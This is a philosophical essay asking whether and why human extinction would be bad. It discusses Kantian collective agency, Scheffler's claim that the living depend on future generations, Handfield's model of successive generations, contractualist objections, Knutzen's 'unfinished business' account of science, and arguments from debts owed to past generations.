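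Suppose the three member states of a federation vote on whether a dam is unsafe, whether unsafe dams must come down, and whether this dam must come down.

| | The dam is unsafe | Unsafe dams must come down | This dam must come down |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State 2 | Yes | No | No |
| State 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each state's are consistent. If the federation adopts the majority view on every question, it will have conclusive reasons to remove the dam and a policy of leaving it up. One solution is to vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from the results. The federation then removes the dam, although two of the three states think it shouldn't. Partly because of cases like this, List and Pettit deny that talk of a group's judgements is just shorthand for what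 its members think.

Humanity has no procedure of this sort for its common affairs. The eradication of smallpox is perhaps the nearest it has come to acting as one agent. Governments agreed on the goal through the World Health Organization, which coordinated the work. Health workers tracked outbreaks and vaccinated people around them, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated. People naturally say that "we" did this. But the organisation could not compel its member governments to take part, and most of humanity had no say in the decision, so humanity is for now at most a potential agent.

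If everyone died tomorrow, no worldwide agent would die with them, because there isn't one. The world would lose the possibility of such an agent. Philosophers who accept the principle of neutrality think it is no loss if a happy person never comes into existence, and it is hard to see why they should think differently about a federation. A defender of Korsgaard could answer that people are already working to create this agent, whereas nobody is working to create most merely possible people. That is a good answer, but it makes the loss a loss to the people doing that work rather than to the agent itself.

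Suppose instead that the federation had existed for three hundred years when humanity died out. Its end need not be bad in itself. Companies close every day, and few people would compare Czechoslovakia's peaceful division into two countries at the end of 1992 to a death. When the collapse of a state is terrible, it is terrible for the people who lose its protection, and extinction leaves nobody who needs protecting. List and Pettit think that group agents are real, but hold that what matters morally is how they affect individuals. Knutzen similarly holds that someone can care about humanity's achievements without treating humanity as having a value beyond that of individual human beings.

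Kant himself imagines an island people who all agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He insists that they first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that they do not share the guilt for his crime, but he does not object to their leaving. They have no duty to remain a people. Unlike the last human beings, the islanders would have other states to live in, but the last human beings would not need a state once they were dead.

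Kant's argument for taxing citizens to relieve the poor does not require them to produce new citizens, although it may seem to when he says that a people has united itself into a society that must be perpetually maintained. The purpose he gives is to keep alive those members who cannot support themselves, which is a duty to existing citizens.

### Capacities that only the species can develop

Kant's universal history offers a different reason for caring whether humanity lasts. He argues that reason, unlike instinct, needs trial, practice and instruction, so a single person would have to live for an enormously long time to learn to use it fully. Human capacities that depend on reason can therefore develop fully only in the species, over perhaps countless generations that each pass on what they have learned.

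Kant thought that rivalry drives this process. He compares people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. But rivalry also leads to war, which wastes resources people could have spent on education. Human capacities can develop fully only if there are just constitutions within states and lawful relations between them. *The hidden plan of nature* (2009), a commentary on the essay, treats the proposition that combines these ideas as the turning point of the argument.

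A world federation is valuable, on this account, because of what people could become under it. This makes it much easier to explain why extinction would be bad, since extinction would end the development that the federation was supposed to make possible. That would be a loss even before the federation existed, because each generation has already contributed something. Kant finds it strange that earlier generations should work on a building that only the last will live in, but he accepts this as unavoidable for a class of rational beings "each of whom dies while the species is immortal". However, the species may not be immortal, and if it dies out early, nobody will live in the building.

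It is less clear why the capacities ought to develop at all. Kant assumes that nature does nothing in vain, so a capacity that never fully developed would be a sort of contradiction. Few people since Darwin have believed this. Kleingeld (1999) explains in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development* that Kant treated progress as a regulative principle, something we have reason to assume although we cannot know it to be true. This protects Kant from the charge of dogmatism, but it makes his essay less useful here. If people assume a purpose in history to help them make sense of it, their assumption cannot show that it would be bad for history to stop.

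Knutzen quotes the same essay with approval, but his argument doesn't rely on nature having a purpose. He values the development of human culture because some of the projects people have taken on are worth completing. This is a more promising use of Kant's idea, but it no longer has anything to do with rights.

### Why a duty to unite is not a duty to continue

Knutzen denies that humanity must survive long enough to create a just world federation, even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds and everyone has a duty to help bring one about. He argues that reasons of justice concern how the human story should go if it continues, and are not reasons to continue it. Making sure that nobody goes hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but nobody would create people so that they would not go hungry. Only the probe could give us a reason to keep the story going, because it might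 discover whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. Knutzen says the same about past injustice, which gives us reasons to remember the victims and make amends but not, he thinks, to perpetuate the species.

The duty to make amends might require humanity to survive for a while. If a government owes compensation over fifty years, somebody has to be there to pay it. But the duty lapses once there are no claimants left to receive it.

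All drivers ought to have insurance, but this is no reason for there to be drivers, and if everyone gave up driving, nobody would be breaking the rule. Similarly, if the duty is that people who live together must unite under common laws, nobody violates it in an empty world.

The details of Kant's theory support this reading. He says that people must leave the state of nature when they are in a relation of "unavoidable coexistence" with others, so Bram could escape his duty to join Ana's court by moving away. Kant also says that a man alone on the earth could not own anything, because nobody else would exist to have obligations towards him. The last human being would therefore have no provisional rights for a state to secure.

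Because the earth is round, we can't avoid other people who already exist, but nothing comparable forces us to share the world with people who don't exist yet. We can choose not to have children, and if everyone freely made that choice, there would be no later generation for us to wrong by failing to unite with it.

*Toward Perpetual Peace* forbids wars of extermination, but that prohibition would not apply to a generation that died peacefully without children. The essay opens with a joke about a Dutch innkeeper who put the words "Eternal Peace" on his sign, under a picture of a burial ground. Kant later returns to the image, warning that a war of extermination could bring perpetual peace only in the graveyard of the human race, and says that such a war must be absolutely forbidden. He is forbidding a way of fighting, and he would forbid it even if a few people were likely to survive.

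Yet the joke does suggest that Kant wanted more than the absence of injustice. A graveyard has no wars, but it isn't the peace people hope for. Korsgaard similarly describes universal justice as a collective project of humanity. If the project is to have people living together justly, then extinction would make it fail, even though it would also end injustice.

This more ambitious reading is attractive, but it needs a premise that the argument about Ana and Bram does not contain, namely that the existence of a just world would be good, and not merely that the existence of an unjust one would be bad. Kant's most emphatic remark about the value of justice is that if justice perished, human life would no longer have any value in the world. This makes the value of human life depend on justice, but it does not imply that human life must continue so that there can be justice.

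### The missing premise

Korsgaard thinks that value is tethered, so to argue from the duty to unite to the badness of extinction, she needs roughly the premise that it is bad for people if the collective agent they are committed to creating never exists or does not last.

Species-being seems to give people a stake in humanity's future, but the term covers both a natural tendency and a moral commitment. The natural tendency does include concern for the future. Kant described something like it when he wrote that human beings cannot be indifferent even to the most remote age that their race may reach. People who feel this way have something to lose if that age never comes. But some people do not, and an argument about rights will not change what they have to lose.

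As a moral commitment, species-being applies to everyone who claims a right, including the contented gardener who never thinks about humanity. It commits her to unite with whoever exists, which gives her a duty to support fair institutions for the people she shares the earth with. But it does not settle whether there should be people in a thousand years. Korsgaard needs an attachment that everyone has and that extends into the distant future. The moral commitment does not extend that far, and not everyone has the natural tendency that does.

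The Kantian argument can establish how many people should belong to the "we". This gives Korsgaard a good reply to the nationalist who cares only about his own country. He claims property and legal protection like everyone else, and if Kant is right, these are claims against people in every other country too, so he cannot consistently demand that they respect his claims while refusing to share institutions with them. But he could accept this, vote for a world federation, and still see nothing wrong if its citizens all decided to be the last generation.

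Practical identity may supply part of what is missing. A woman who has spent her life working for international justice, and who values herself for doing so, may find that her work has lost much of its point if nobody will live under the institutions she helped to build. This would be a real loss to her, but it would come from her commitment to her work, and she would suffer much the same loss if that work had been in medicine or the theatre. The duty to create a world federation would explain why her project was worthy, but it would not explain why its failure was bad for her.

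It is also unclear whether the reformer would lose anything if extinction came suddenly, after she had died believing that her work would last. Kant thinks the living can injure the dead. He says that someone who slanders him a hundred years from now injures him already, because a person's claim to a good name does not depend on when he is alive. If Kant is right, this supports Korsgaard's view that a person can have a stake in what happens after her death. But the right to a good name is a right against survivors, so nobody can violate it if there are none. The reformer would need a claim to have others carry on her work, and Kant's example gives her only a claim that they not lie about her.

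## The last generation: what the living lose when no one follows them

A reformer who learns that nobody will live under the institutions she helped build loses something while she is still alive. Samuel Scheffler, whom Korsgaard cites on this kind of loss, thinks nearly everyone would suffer it. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose they will live to a normal age, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects few readers would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they wouldn't be there to see it.

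The asteroid would also kill the reader's friends and children, so grief for them might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone is infertile and no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but James describes a population sinking into boredom and despair. The government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, in case fertility returns, and people lavish attention on dolls and pets.

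Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would see less reason to do many of the things they now do, care less about them, and doubt that they were worth doing. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, and governments don't treat this as a crisis. Infertility would not make anyone die sooner. It would only prevent strangers from existing, yet people would treat it as a catastrophe. Scheffler argues that, in this respect, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

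### Four activities

Cancer research depends on later people in two ways. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of patients over a long time, so even a cure found tomorrow would lose most of its value if no more people were born. Researchers would therefore be put off if they knew no one would follow them. Scheffler agrees that this may sound trivial, since nobody pursues goals they know are unreachable, but he points out that researchers cheerfully pursue goals they expect others to reach after their own deaths.

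A novelist in an infertile world could still finish her book and find readers within her lifetime. But many novelists also hope for later readers, and her readership would shrink every year until it reached zero. *Why should we care if humans die out?* (Sinclair, 2020) describes related activities, including philosophy, sport and religion, that get some of their meaning from belonging to a long tradition. The last world chess champion would still have won her match, but nobody would grow up studying her games.

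Few people would want to have children who were certain to die within thirty days of their parents. Universal infertility would take away the choice, but it would also affect parents who already had children. These parents would still feed and love their children, but much of bringing up a child is preparing the child for a place in a society that will outlast the parents. The youngest children would be preparing for a society with nobody younger than themselves.

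Scheffler thinks the last generation might lose even pleasures that don't seem to require later people, such as listening to music. James's narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but seldom does. Scheffler suggests that we value such pleasures as parts of a good human life, and that our idea of a good life may assume a place in a chain of generations. He admits that this is speculative, and it is the least convincing of his examples. He accepts that some things would matter as much as ever, such as relief from severe pain, and probably friendship. Games may also keep their value, since their goals, like putting a hotel on a Monopoly board, never mattered outside the game.

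Scheffler acknowledges that all of this rests on imagination. People might also be upset for more selfish reasons, since the youngest in an infertile world would grow old with nobody to nurse them. Scheffler replies that even if robots looked after them in comfort, he finds it incredible that everyone would face the end calmly. He also says that he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human being on earth. That choice is poor evidence because it combines extinction with solitude. Many people would dread being alone on the planet even if they knew it would be repopulated after their death.

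Scheffler also distinguishes between what people would feel and what would be true. Suppose a drug could make everyone in the infertile world believe that births were about to resume. The cancer researchers might return to their laboratories, but Scheffler thinks nobody considering the drug beforehand would expect it to make the research worthwhile again. We seem to believe that the value of such work depends on whether later people will actually exist, not just on our confidence that they will. We could be mistaken, though Scheffler finds that hard to believe about cancer research. He is undecided about a historian who abandons a study of Bulgarian military history. If the belief is correct, even extinction without warning would leave the researcher's work worth less than she thought.

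### Dying people, and projects that only make things better

A person with a month to live can still find much value in that month. Rulli (2021), in *On value dependence and meliorative projects*, asks why humanity should be different. Scheffler anticipates and rejects the comparison, and Rulli disputes his objection.

His lectures suggest one reason to resist the comparison. The dying woman can expect others to finish her research, read her letters and bring up her children, while the last generation can't. This is a good answer for research and novels, but a much weaker one for music. If she spends her last afternoon listening to Bach, it is hard to believe that her pleasure depends on an unspoken assumption that people will still be alive in the twenty-third century.

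Rulli's other criticism concerns meliorative projects, which aim to improve people's lives. A cure for cancer will be valuable if there are people who would otherwise get cancer, but as with Knutzen's example of hunger, it doesn't follow that there should be such people. Universal infertility would even bring about part of what cancer researchers want, because within about a century nobody would be dying of cancer.

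The researcher would still lose something, since it is sad to discover that hardly anyone will use a treatment she has spent decades on. But her disappointment is a weak reason to want more people. Scheffler's examples of the novel and the chess tradition are stronger, because a novelist usually wants readers for what they will find in the book, not because they have an ailment it will cure.

### Attachment to humanity

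In his later work, Scheffler puts less weight on the loss of purpose and more on what people already love. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) says that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from existing attachments and from a "conservative disposition", in a non-political sense, to preserve what we value. On his account, valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. A person who values her city's old library also sees reasons to look after it and feels distress if it burns down. It would be odd for her to value it and not care whether it lasted.

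*Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters, 2020) explains that Scheffler finds four kinds of reason to care about future generations. First, we have an interest in later people because our activities depend on them. Second, many of us love humanity itself. Third, we value particular things, such as works of art and traditions, that would disappear with humanity. The fourth reason is reciprocity, since later people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for some of the value of what we do.

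The first of these reasons can look selfish. Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, says it would be "somewhat grotesque" to consider the possible happiness of quadrillions of people and think about whether their existence makes one's own cycle ride to work more satisfying. Scheffler denies that this is his view. He says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us, so they can't matter only because we have that interest. Greaves finds this reply obscure and thinks it leaves the appeal to interest with nothing of its own to add.

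The reply seems right about human psychology. The researcher wouldn't mind failing to help future patients if she had never cared about them. But the reply changes what we can learn from the infertile world. If people despair because they have lost something they love, their despair is a sign of the loss, and may be only a small part of it. A grieving person's unhappiness isn't the main thing that is bad about her friend's death. Scheffler's later view therefore shifts attention from the losses of the living to the value of humanity.

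We can still ask whether humanity deserves this love. Greaves complains that Scheffler mostly describes what we care about, so "why worry about future generations?" becomes "why love humanity?" Meijers and Wolters doubt that anyone could answer that second question without some moral commitment. They also suspect that Scheffler's reasons are much weaker than the moral ones. Similarly, people in rich countries may have reasons of their own to want an end to global poverty, but those reasons are trivial compared with what poverty does to the poor.

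Wallace, in a paper on Scheffler's book, argues that people who love humanity love a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings through its history, not a biological species as such. He adds that this love gives us no direct reason to care what happens to individual future people. A person can want English literature to continue without having feelings about the particular writers who will be working in 2300.

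Scheffler gives a partial answer in his earlier lectures. He concludes that we don't only want later people to share our values and keep up our traditions. We know that our descendants' values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always like, and we still want there to be human beings. Wallace can accept much of this, because he thinks a history full of change is part of what people love. He and Scheffler would disagree only about a case in which human bodies survived but that history did not.

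### Does it matter when the last generation comes?

Some generation will be the last, whatever anyone does. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) concludes that, from an impersonal point of view, it makes no difference when this happens. He compares people's dismay about imminent extinction with that of a couple who had counted on having children and find that they can't. Wanting others to come after us is a reasonable part of a good life, but each generation wants this on its own behalf, and other considerations can outweigh it.

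Lenman disagrees with people who say that humanity would die young if it died now, because he thinks a species has no natural lifespan. Whether today is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity happens to last. He argues that it makes sense to call early extinction tragic only if history has a goal, as Kant believed, and he thinks few people now believe it does.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, builds this idea into a simple model. He divides the well-being of a generation into private goods, which it produces and enjoys by itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. If there are *n* generations in all, the well-being of generation *i* is

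wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

where *p* stands for private goods and *s* for shared ones. Suppose that every generation has private goods worth 6, and gains another 4 if at least one more generation follows it.

| | History ends with generation 100 | History ends with generation 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of generations 1 to 99 | 10 | 10 |
| Generation 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Generation 101 | never exists | 6 |

Whenever history ends, one generation goes without the shared goods, so from an impartial view, extending history only moves that misfortune to someone else. Yet generation 100 gains 4 from having children, and generation 101 can't complain of being worse off, since it would otherwise not have existed. Each generation therefore has a good reason to put off the end. Handfield calls such reasons partial, because they are strongest for the people whose projects are at stake, and he thinks they are the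 most powerful reasons we have to prolong the species. In his view, extinction mainly harms people who live near the end.

Adding generation 101 also raises the total from 996 to 1,006, and a defender of the welfare explanation would count all ten units as a gain. Handfield grants for the sake of argument that adding good lives makes the world better, but he points out that, by the same reasoning, adding bad lives makes it worse. In about five billion years the sun will swell into a red giant, and the earth will be too hot to live on long before that. Even people who escaped to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. If conditions were so harsh that generation 101's private goods came to minus 20, generation 100 would still gain 4 by having children, but the children's lives would be wretched. Handfield expects that people in this position will find it very hard to admit that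 they ought to stop having children.

The model doesn't settle how many later generations a project needs. Handfield notes that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would damage his work much more than Plato's, so the "last generation" may be several. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because billions of years seem irrelevant to homework. Scheffler can't say exactly why they are, and suggests that we don't know how to think about such long periods. Handfield's assumption that a project needs people to pursue it for a substantial but finite time is more satisfactory, because a novel that people enjoy for ten thousand years doesn't fail when they eventually stop reading it.

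### Who could complain?

A loss can be bad without anyone having done wrong. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) examines the question of wrongdoing using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism. Roughly, an act is wrong under this theory if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person may object only on her own behalf or on behalf of another individual.

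Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint and no individual can complain about the end of civilisation in itself. By this standard, a group that secretly sterilised the world would wrong almost everyone, but if everyone freely and contentedly decided to be the last generation, it is hard to see whom they would wrong.

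Scheffler's losses fit awkwardly into her scheme. Despair is a psychological trauma, but a researcher whose work has lost its point may be worse off even if she never finds out. Meijers and Wolters suggest a way to include the researcher's loss. If justice requires us to protect people's ability to live by their own idea of a good life, then we may owe it to our contemporaries, rather than to future people, to make sure that others come after us.

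Such a duty would have to be limited. Somebody has to bear the children, and a woman who doesn't want any has a much stronger complaint against being made to have them than a novelist has against losing her future readers. The losses Scheffler describes could strengthen the case against a person who imposes extinction on others, but they don't give anyone a right to have others reproduce.

### Do the living need a collective agent?

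Scheffler says that valuing is partly a collective activity, and that things matter to us against the background of humanity's continuing history. This sounds like Korsgaard's "we", but it doesn't require humanity to decide or act as one. The tradition of writing novels has lasted for centuries without a single body governing it. Cancer research needs laboratories, hospitals and a way to organise clinical trials, but many separate institutions can provide these.

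For most of Scheffler's purposes, it is enough that people will live after us, whether or not humanity can act as a collective agent. A world federation of the kind Kant hoped for could pass laws and speak for everyone, but if all its members had become infertile, its novelists would still run out of readers. Two hundred quarrelling countries with plenty of children would supply those readers, even though humanity would be no more of an agent than it is today.

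The people who follow us don't all have to care about us. A patient benefits from a drug whether or not she has heard of the chemist who discovered it. A reader has to take an interest in the book, but not in its author's happiness. The people who carry on a tradition need to value it themselves, and this case comes closest to a "we", since they usually think of earlier members as their predecessors. Species-being may explain why so many people want this, but the tradition could be as small as a village choir.

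### If the heirs were not human

The last human generation might know that a successor would follow it, so that extinction would be terminal but not final. In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of intelligent persons suddenly appearing on earth as human beings die out. He thinks their existence might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival. People like to picture a future in which they would still feel at home, as if they had left a party early, and he doubts a nonhuman species could give them this.

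Handfield is more open to nonhuman successors. He thinks those who continue our projects need not be *Homo sapiens*, but they must be culturally continuous with us. If unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy happened to produce everything we had hoped to achieve, he thinks that would add nothing to our well-being.

For the cancer researcher, the heirs' biology matters more than their culture. Her work would keep its point if they developed similar tumours and could use her results. Dogs get cancer but couldn't apply her research. Machines and engineered descendants immune to cancer would have no use for the treatment. She might be delighted that they didn't need it, which supports Rulli's view that her project was never a reason to want patients.

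The novelist needs heirs who can understand her, but they may not need an unbroken tradition. Nobody had been able to read the *Epic of Gilgamesh* for well over a thousand years when scholars deciphered it in the nineteenth century, and it then gained millions of readers who had inherited almost nothing directly from its poets. Nonhuman readers who learned English from an archive could likewise read a modern author, but they would need enough in common with us to see what the book was about. A reader who had never been young, for example, might follow every sentence of *The Catcher in the Rye* without understanding why its hero was unhappy.

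Handfield describes a case that shows how much an audience matters. He asks whether preserving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for some time after everyone is dead would be worth one person getting a painful kick in the shins, and he can't believe that it would. But if nonhuman visitors were going to come and love the paintings, many people would accept the kick.

Heirs could do the least for parents facing the asteroid, whose children would die anyway. In the infertile world, heirs could keep the youngest people company and give them someone to teach. Adoption shows that people can bring up a child who isn't biologically theirs, so a nonhuman child might let people be parents again if it had a real childhood, with things to learn and a life of its own to grow into. James's dolls are no substitute because with a doll there is nobody to bring up.

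If the pleasure of listening to music is complete in itself, it doesn't depend on having successors. If James is right that despair would spoil it, successors could help only by relieving the despair. They would have to exist for a novel to have future readers, but they could relieve despair only if people knew about them and felt that the future was still partly their own. That is unusually difficult in Scheffler's example, because his new species arrives suddenly and has no shared history with us. A generation that had grown up with its successors, taught them and quarrelled with them might feel differently about leaving them the concert halls.

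## Science left unfinished: humanity's projects as collective achievements

A woman who has never studied physics might think it a pity if humanity died out a year before physicists found a single theory of all the forces of nature. She minds that people got so far and then stopped. Unlike Scheffler's cancer researcher, she has done no work that the theory would complete, and she may not expect it to make anyone happier.

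In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett similarly wanted humanity to continue because he saw its past as "an exciting story that involves some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete". The happiness that possible people might enjoy gave him no reason to create them, though he argued that when it is wrong to create a miserable child, this is because an actual person would then be miserable. He hinted at a duty to finish important business, but in the end he treated this wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference and did not claim to derive it from any principle.

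Knutzen tries to support the preference with a reason that other people ought to accept. Unlike Bennett, he thinks that creating a happy person plausibly benefits that person, so unfinished business can add to the welfare explanation rather than replace it. He therefore avoids the problem of greedy neutrality, in which adding people can cancel other gains. Anyone who wants Bennett's conclusion while accepting neutrality still faces that problem.

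### Keeping going and getting somewhere

Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing an activity, which he calls perpetuation-value, from the value of approaching or reaching its goal, which he calls progress-value. Painting has perpetuation-value but probably not progress-value. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years", and nobody expects painting to be completed. Science has a goal, which Knutzen describes as the systematic comprehension of nature, and people can get closer to it even if finite minds can never reach it.

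Scheffler's appeal to what people already love mainly supports perpetuating those things. Knutzen observes that it would give each generation little reason for regret if culture never changed again. In Knutzen's own view, such a standstill would be a loss as long as any important work remained undone.

A project is not worth finishing just because it is unfinished. Knutzen says a climber has reason to complete a climb only if reaching the top would be worthwhile for some other reason, such as being an accomplishment. Someone halfway through memorising the number plates in a car park can stop, because knowing them all would not be worthwhile.

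Physics fits this account better than some other sciences because a final theory of the basic forces is at least imaginable. Historians get more to study every year, and biologists will have new organisms to describe for as long as life evolves. Still, most sciences contain questions that people could settle, such as how life on earth began, and those would be enough for Knutzen's argument.

### A relay race across generations

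Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, sixty years after his death. Knutzen compares such achievements to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died during the race. People who work on something they will never see completed can therefore think that they may share in the achievement.

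Knutzen warns that it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future mainly because of one's own small contribution to it. People who cannot contribute to physics can still want it to succeed, and he thinks some achievements are important no matter who contributes to them. The loss also doesn't depend on anyone's despair, because physics would be just as unfinished if an asteroid killed everyone in their sleep as if they had seen it coming.

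### Meaning and happiness

Most people would agree that scientific progress is good when it cures diseases or makes work easier. Knutzen claims that it can be good even if it makes nobody better off.

He starts with individual lives, using the philosopher Susan Wolf's distinction between meaning and happiness. Parents want their daughter's life to have enough meaning, but few would want her to sacrifice everything else to get as much of it as possible. Meaning may be part of what is good for her, but it can conflict with other things that are good for her.

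Knutzen then imagines that in a million years, physical limits have ended cultural progress. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world. Their individual lives may be full of meaning, but human history is no longer leading anywhere. He thinks a history that led to the discovery of how common intelligent life is in the universe would be more meaningful, even if the people in it were no happier.

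He tests the idea with two pairs of futures. Average welfare is the same in all four, so a future with more people has more total welfare. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Pair | Future | Generations | People in each | Total lives | Scientific progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long stagnation | 10,000 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | Little |
| 1 | Brief flowering | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | As much as humanity is capable of |
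| 2 | Brief and crowded | 100 | 100 billion | 10 trillion | Little |
| 2 | Long and sparse | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | A great deal |

Anyone who cares only about total welfare should choose the long stagnation and the brief, crowded future, since each contains ten times as much welfare as its alternative. Knutzen thinks there is also some reason to choose the flowering and the long, sparse future, because they are more meaningful. The flowering is shorter than the stagnation, but the sparse future is longer than the crowded one, so a preference for long histories can't explain both judgements.

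These choices will not persuade someone who is sure that only welfare matters. Knutzen also does not say how much meaning should count, so a person could agree that progress counts for something and still choose the nine trillion extra good lives every time.

Knutzen considers the worry that progress without any gain in welfare would be pointless. Suppose people spread out across a continent holding lamps in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it from there and nobody gets anything out of taking part. He agrees that this would be pointless, and that a pattern of discoveries has no value independent of beings for whom discovery is valuable. He replies that science is different because it aims at something worth having, and people can identify with it and find meaning in contributing. This reply seems to require that somebody cares about the result, though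 it does not reduce the value of science to welfare.

### When the work is done

The value that Knutzen describes is bounded because a complete theory cannot become more complete, whereas there is no limit in principle to how many happy lives the world could contain. If humanity finished physics and every other worthwhile goal-directed project, and then died out the next day, it would leave no business unfinished. The same would be true if it had never begun any such project. Knutzen admits that many people will find this implausible, and replies that he is explaining only part of what makes extinction bad.

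Knutzen's view also has an odd consequence if science speeds up. Suppose people with very capable machines completed all of humanity's existing projects in fifty years. Knutzen allows that they could take on new projects, but if they hadn't done so by then, unfinished business would give them no reason to want humanity to survive any longer.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that the reasons Knutzen appeals to are not so limited. According to Wolf, a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects, which include ongoing activities as well as tasks with an end. If the same is true of humanity, art and moral work should count too, and the reasons they provide might never run out. When builders complete the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, more than 140 years after they began, people will still not be finished making beautiful things. Most countries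 have outlawed slavery, but they must keep enforcing the ban.

Masny also thinks that a humanity with no worthwhile projects would have a reason to begin some, as a person drifting through life would, and so might have a reason to survive long enough to do so. This is less convincing, because the drifting person already exists and her life will lack meaning unless she finds something worth doing. It doesn't follow that anybody had a reason to create her so that she could find it. Knutzen avoids this problem by starting from projects that people have already taken on.

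Knutzen and Masny also disagree about time. Knutzen criticises the welfare explanation because it implies that a universe with one enormous generation would be better than a universe with a trillion smaller ones, if the enormous generation contained more welfare. He regards his own view as essentially historical. Masny compares a future in which billions of people complete science in fifty years with one in which the same number of people do the same work over five thousand years. He finds them about equally meaningful, which suggests that the length of a history does not matter in itself.

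Masny seems right about length, but history can also matter because humanity may leave projects unfinished. On Knutzen's view, a successor could finish humanity's business only by continuing those projects. If Masny is right, it seems that a successor that had never heard of human science could create just as much collective meaning with its own projects.

### Whose business?

Korsgaard hopes that humanity will become a collective agent, with institutions that can decide and act for everyone. Physics has no institution that decides which theory humanity accepts, and physicists change their minds individually. If a project could be humanity's only after a collective agent had adopted it, physics would not yet be humanity's project.

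Knutzen does not think that a collective subject with its own moral status is necessary. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is an entity that matters over and above its members. This doesn't quite contradict Korsgaard, because a group could make decisions without mattering morally in itself. But Knutzen's account doesn't seem to require a group that makes decisions either. People can share an achievement if each does part of the work and later workers build on what earlier ones did.

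Scientists across generations are connected much more loosely than a relay team, whose members enter a race together, agree on a running order and know where the finishing line is. Isaac Newton made no agreement with today's physicists, and he devoted years to alchemy and biblical chronology. But they use his results and are still working on some of his questions, which seems enough for a shared project. Such a project also reaches further into the past than Korsgaard's agent could, because a world federation founded next century might adopt physics as its official programme but could not include Newton as a citizen.

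A reviewer asked Knutzen whose business was unfinished, since for much of history only privileged people from a few cultures took part in science, sometimes at the expense of other people's projects. He answers that "humanity's business" is a placeholder for whatever human business is of the right kind. He adds that leaving a project unfinished can be bad even if not everyone shares it, and that science appeals very widely and may, at least in aspiration, be open to everyone. He accepts that worthwhile projects can conflict. Many Native Hawaiians, for example, have opposed a giant telescope on Mauna Kea, a mountain they hold sacred. He treats what to do about such conflicts as a separate question of justice.

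This is a fair reply, but it means that physics is "humanity's" only in the sense that human beings have done it and others could join in. A person does not share in the achievement just by being human, so it is less obvious that only humans could share in it.

### Debts to the dead

Another argument from the past appeals to what we owe people who made sacrifices for us. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) argues on this basis that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. Finneron-Burns had suggested that an act is wrong only if some individual could object to it. Kaczmarek and Beard accept for the sake of argument that people who will never exist cannot object, but they think our forebears can.

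Kaczmarek and Beard ask us to imagine that Jeff needs a liver transplant and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, shortening Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would think Jeff had wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard draw a general principle from such cases. If someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will allow another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

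During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, several botanists starved while guarding a collection of seeds, including rice, that they could have eaten. They wanted plant breeders to have the seeds after the war. If making people's sacrifices less worthwhile wrongs them, then a later generation that chose extinction would wrong these botanists.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns argued that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument depends on an unsupported assumption about whether people benefit from being brought into existence. She also denied that we would betray our forebears' trust, because trust requires an agreement and we have none with them. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, they would not betray her by spending it on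 a new kitchen.

Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified. She trusted them to take account of the reasons her gift gave them, and that trust did not require an agreement. But saving all the money would be a sacrifice for them too, and might be too much to ask.

Kaczmarek and Beard also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. The Leningrad seeds had already helped to feed people by the end of the twentieth century, and every later harvest makes the botanists' deaths a little more worthwhile. In their view, whether we have a duty to add to this depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, how much we would have to give up to help, and how well the duty fits with burdens we would be willing to take on anyway.

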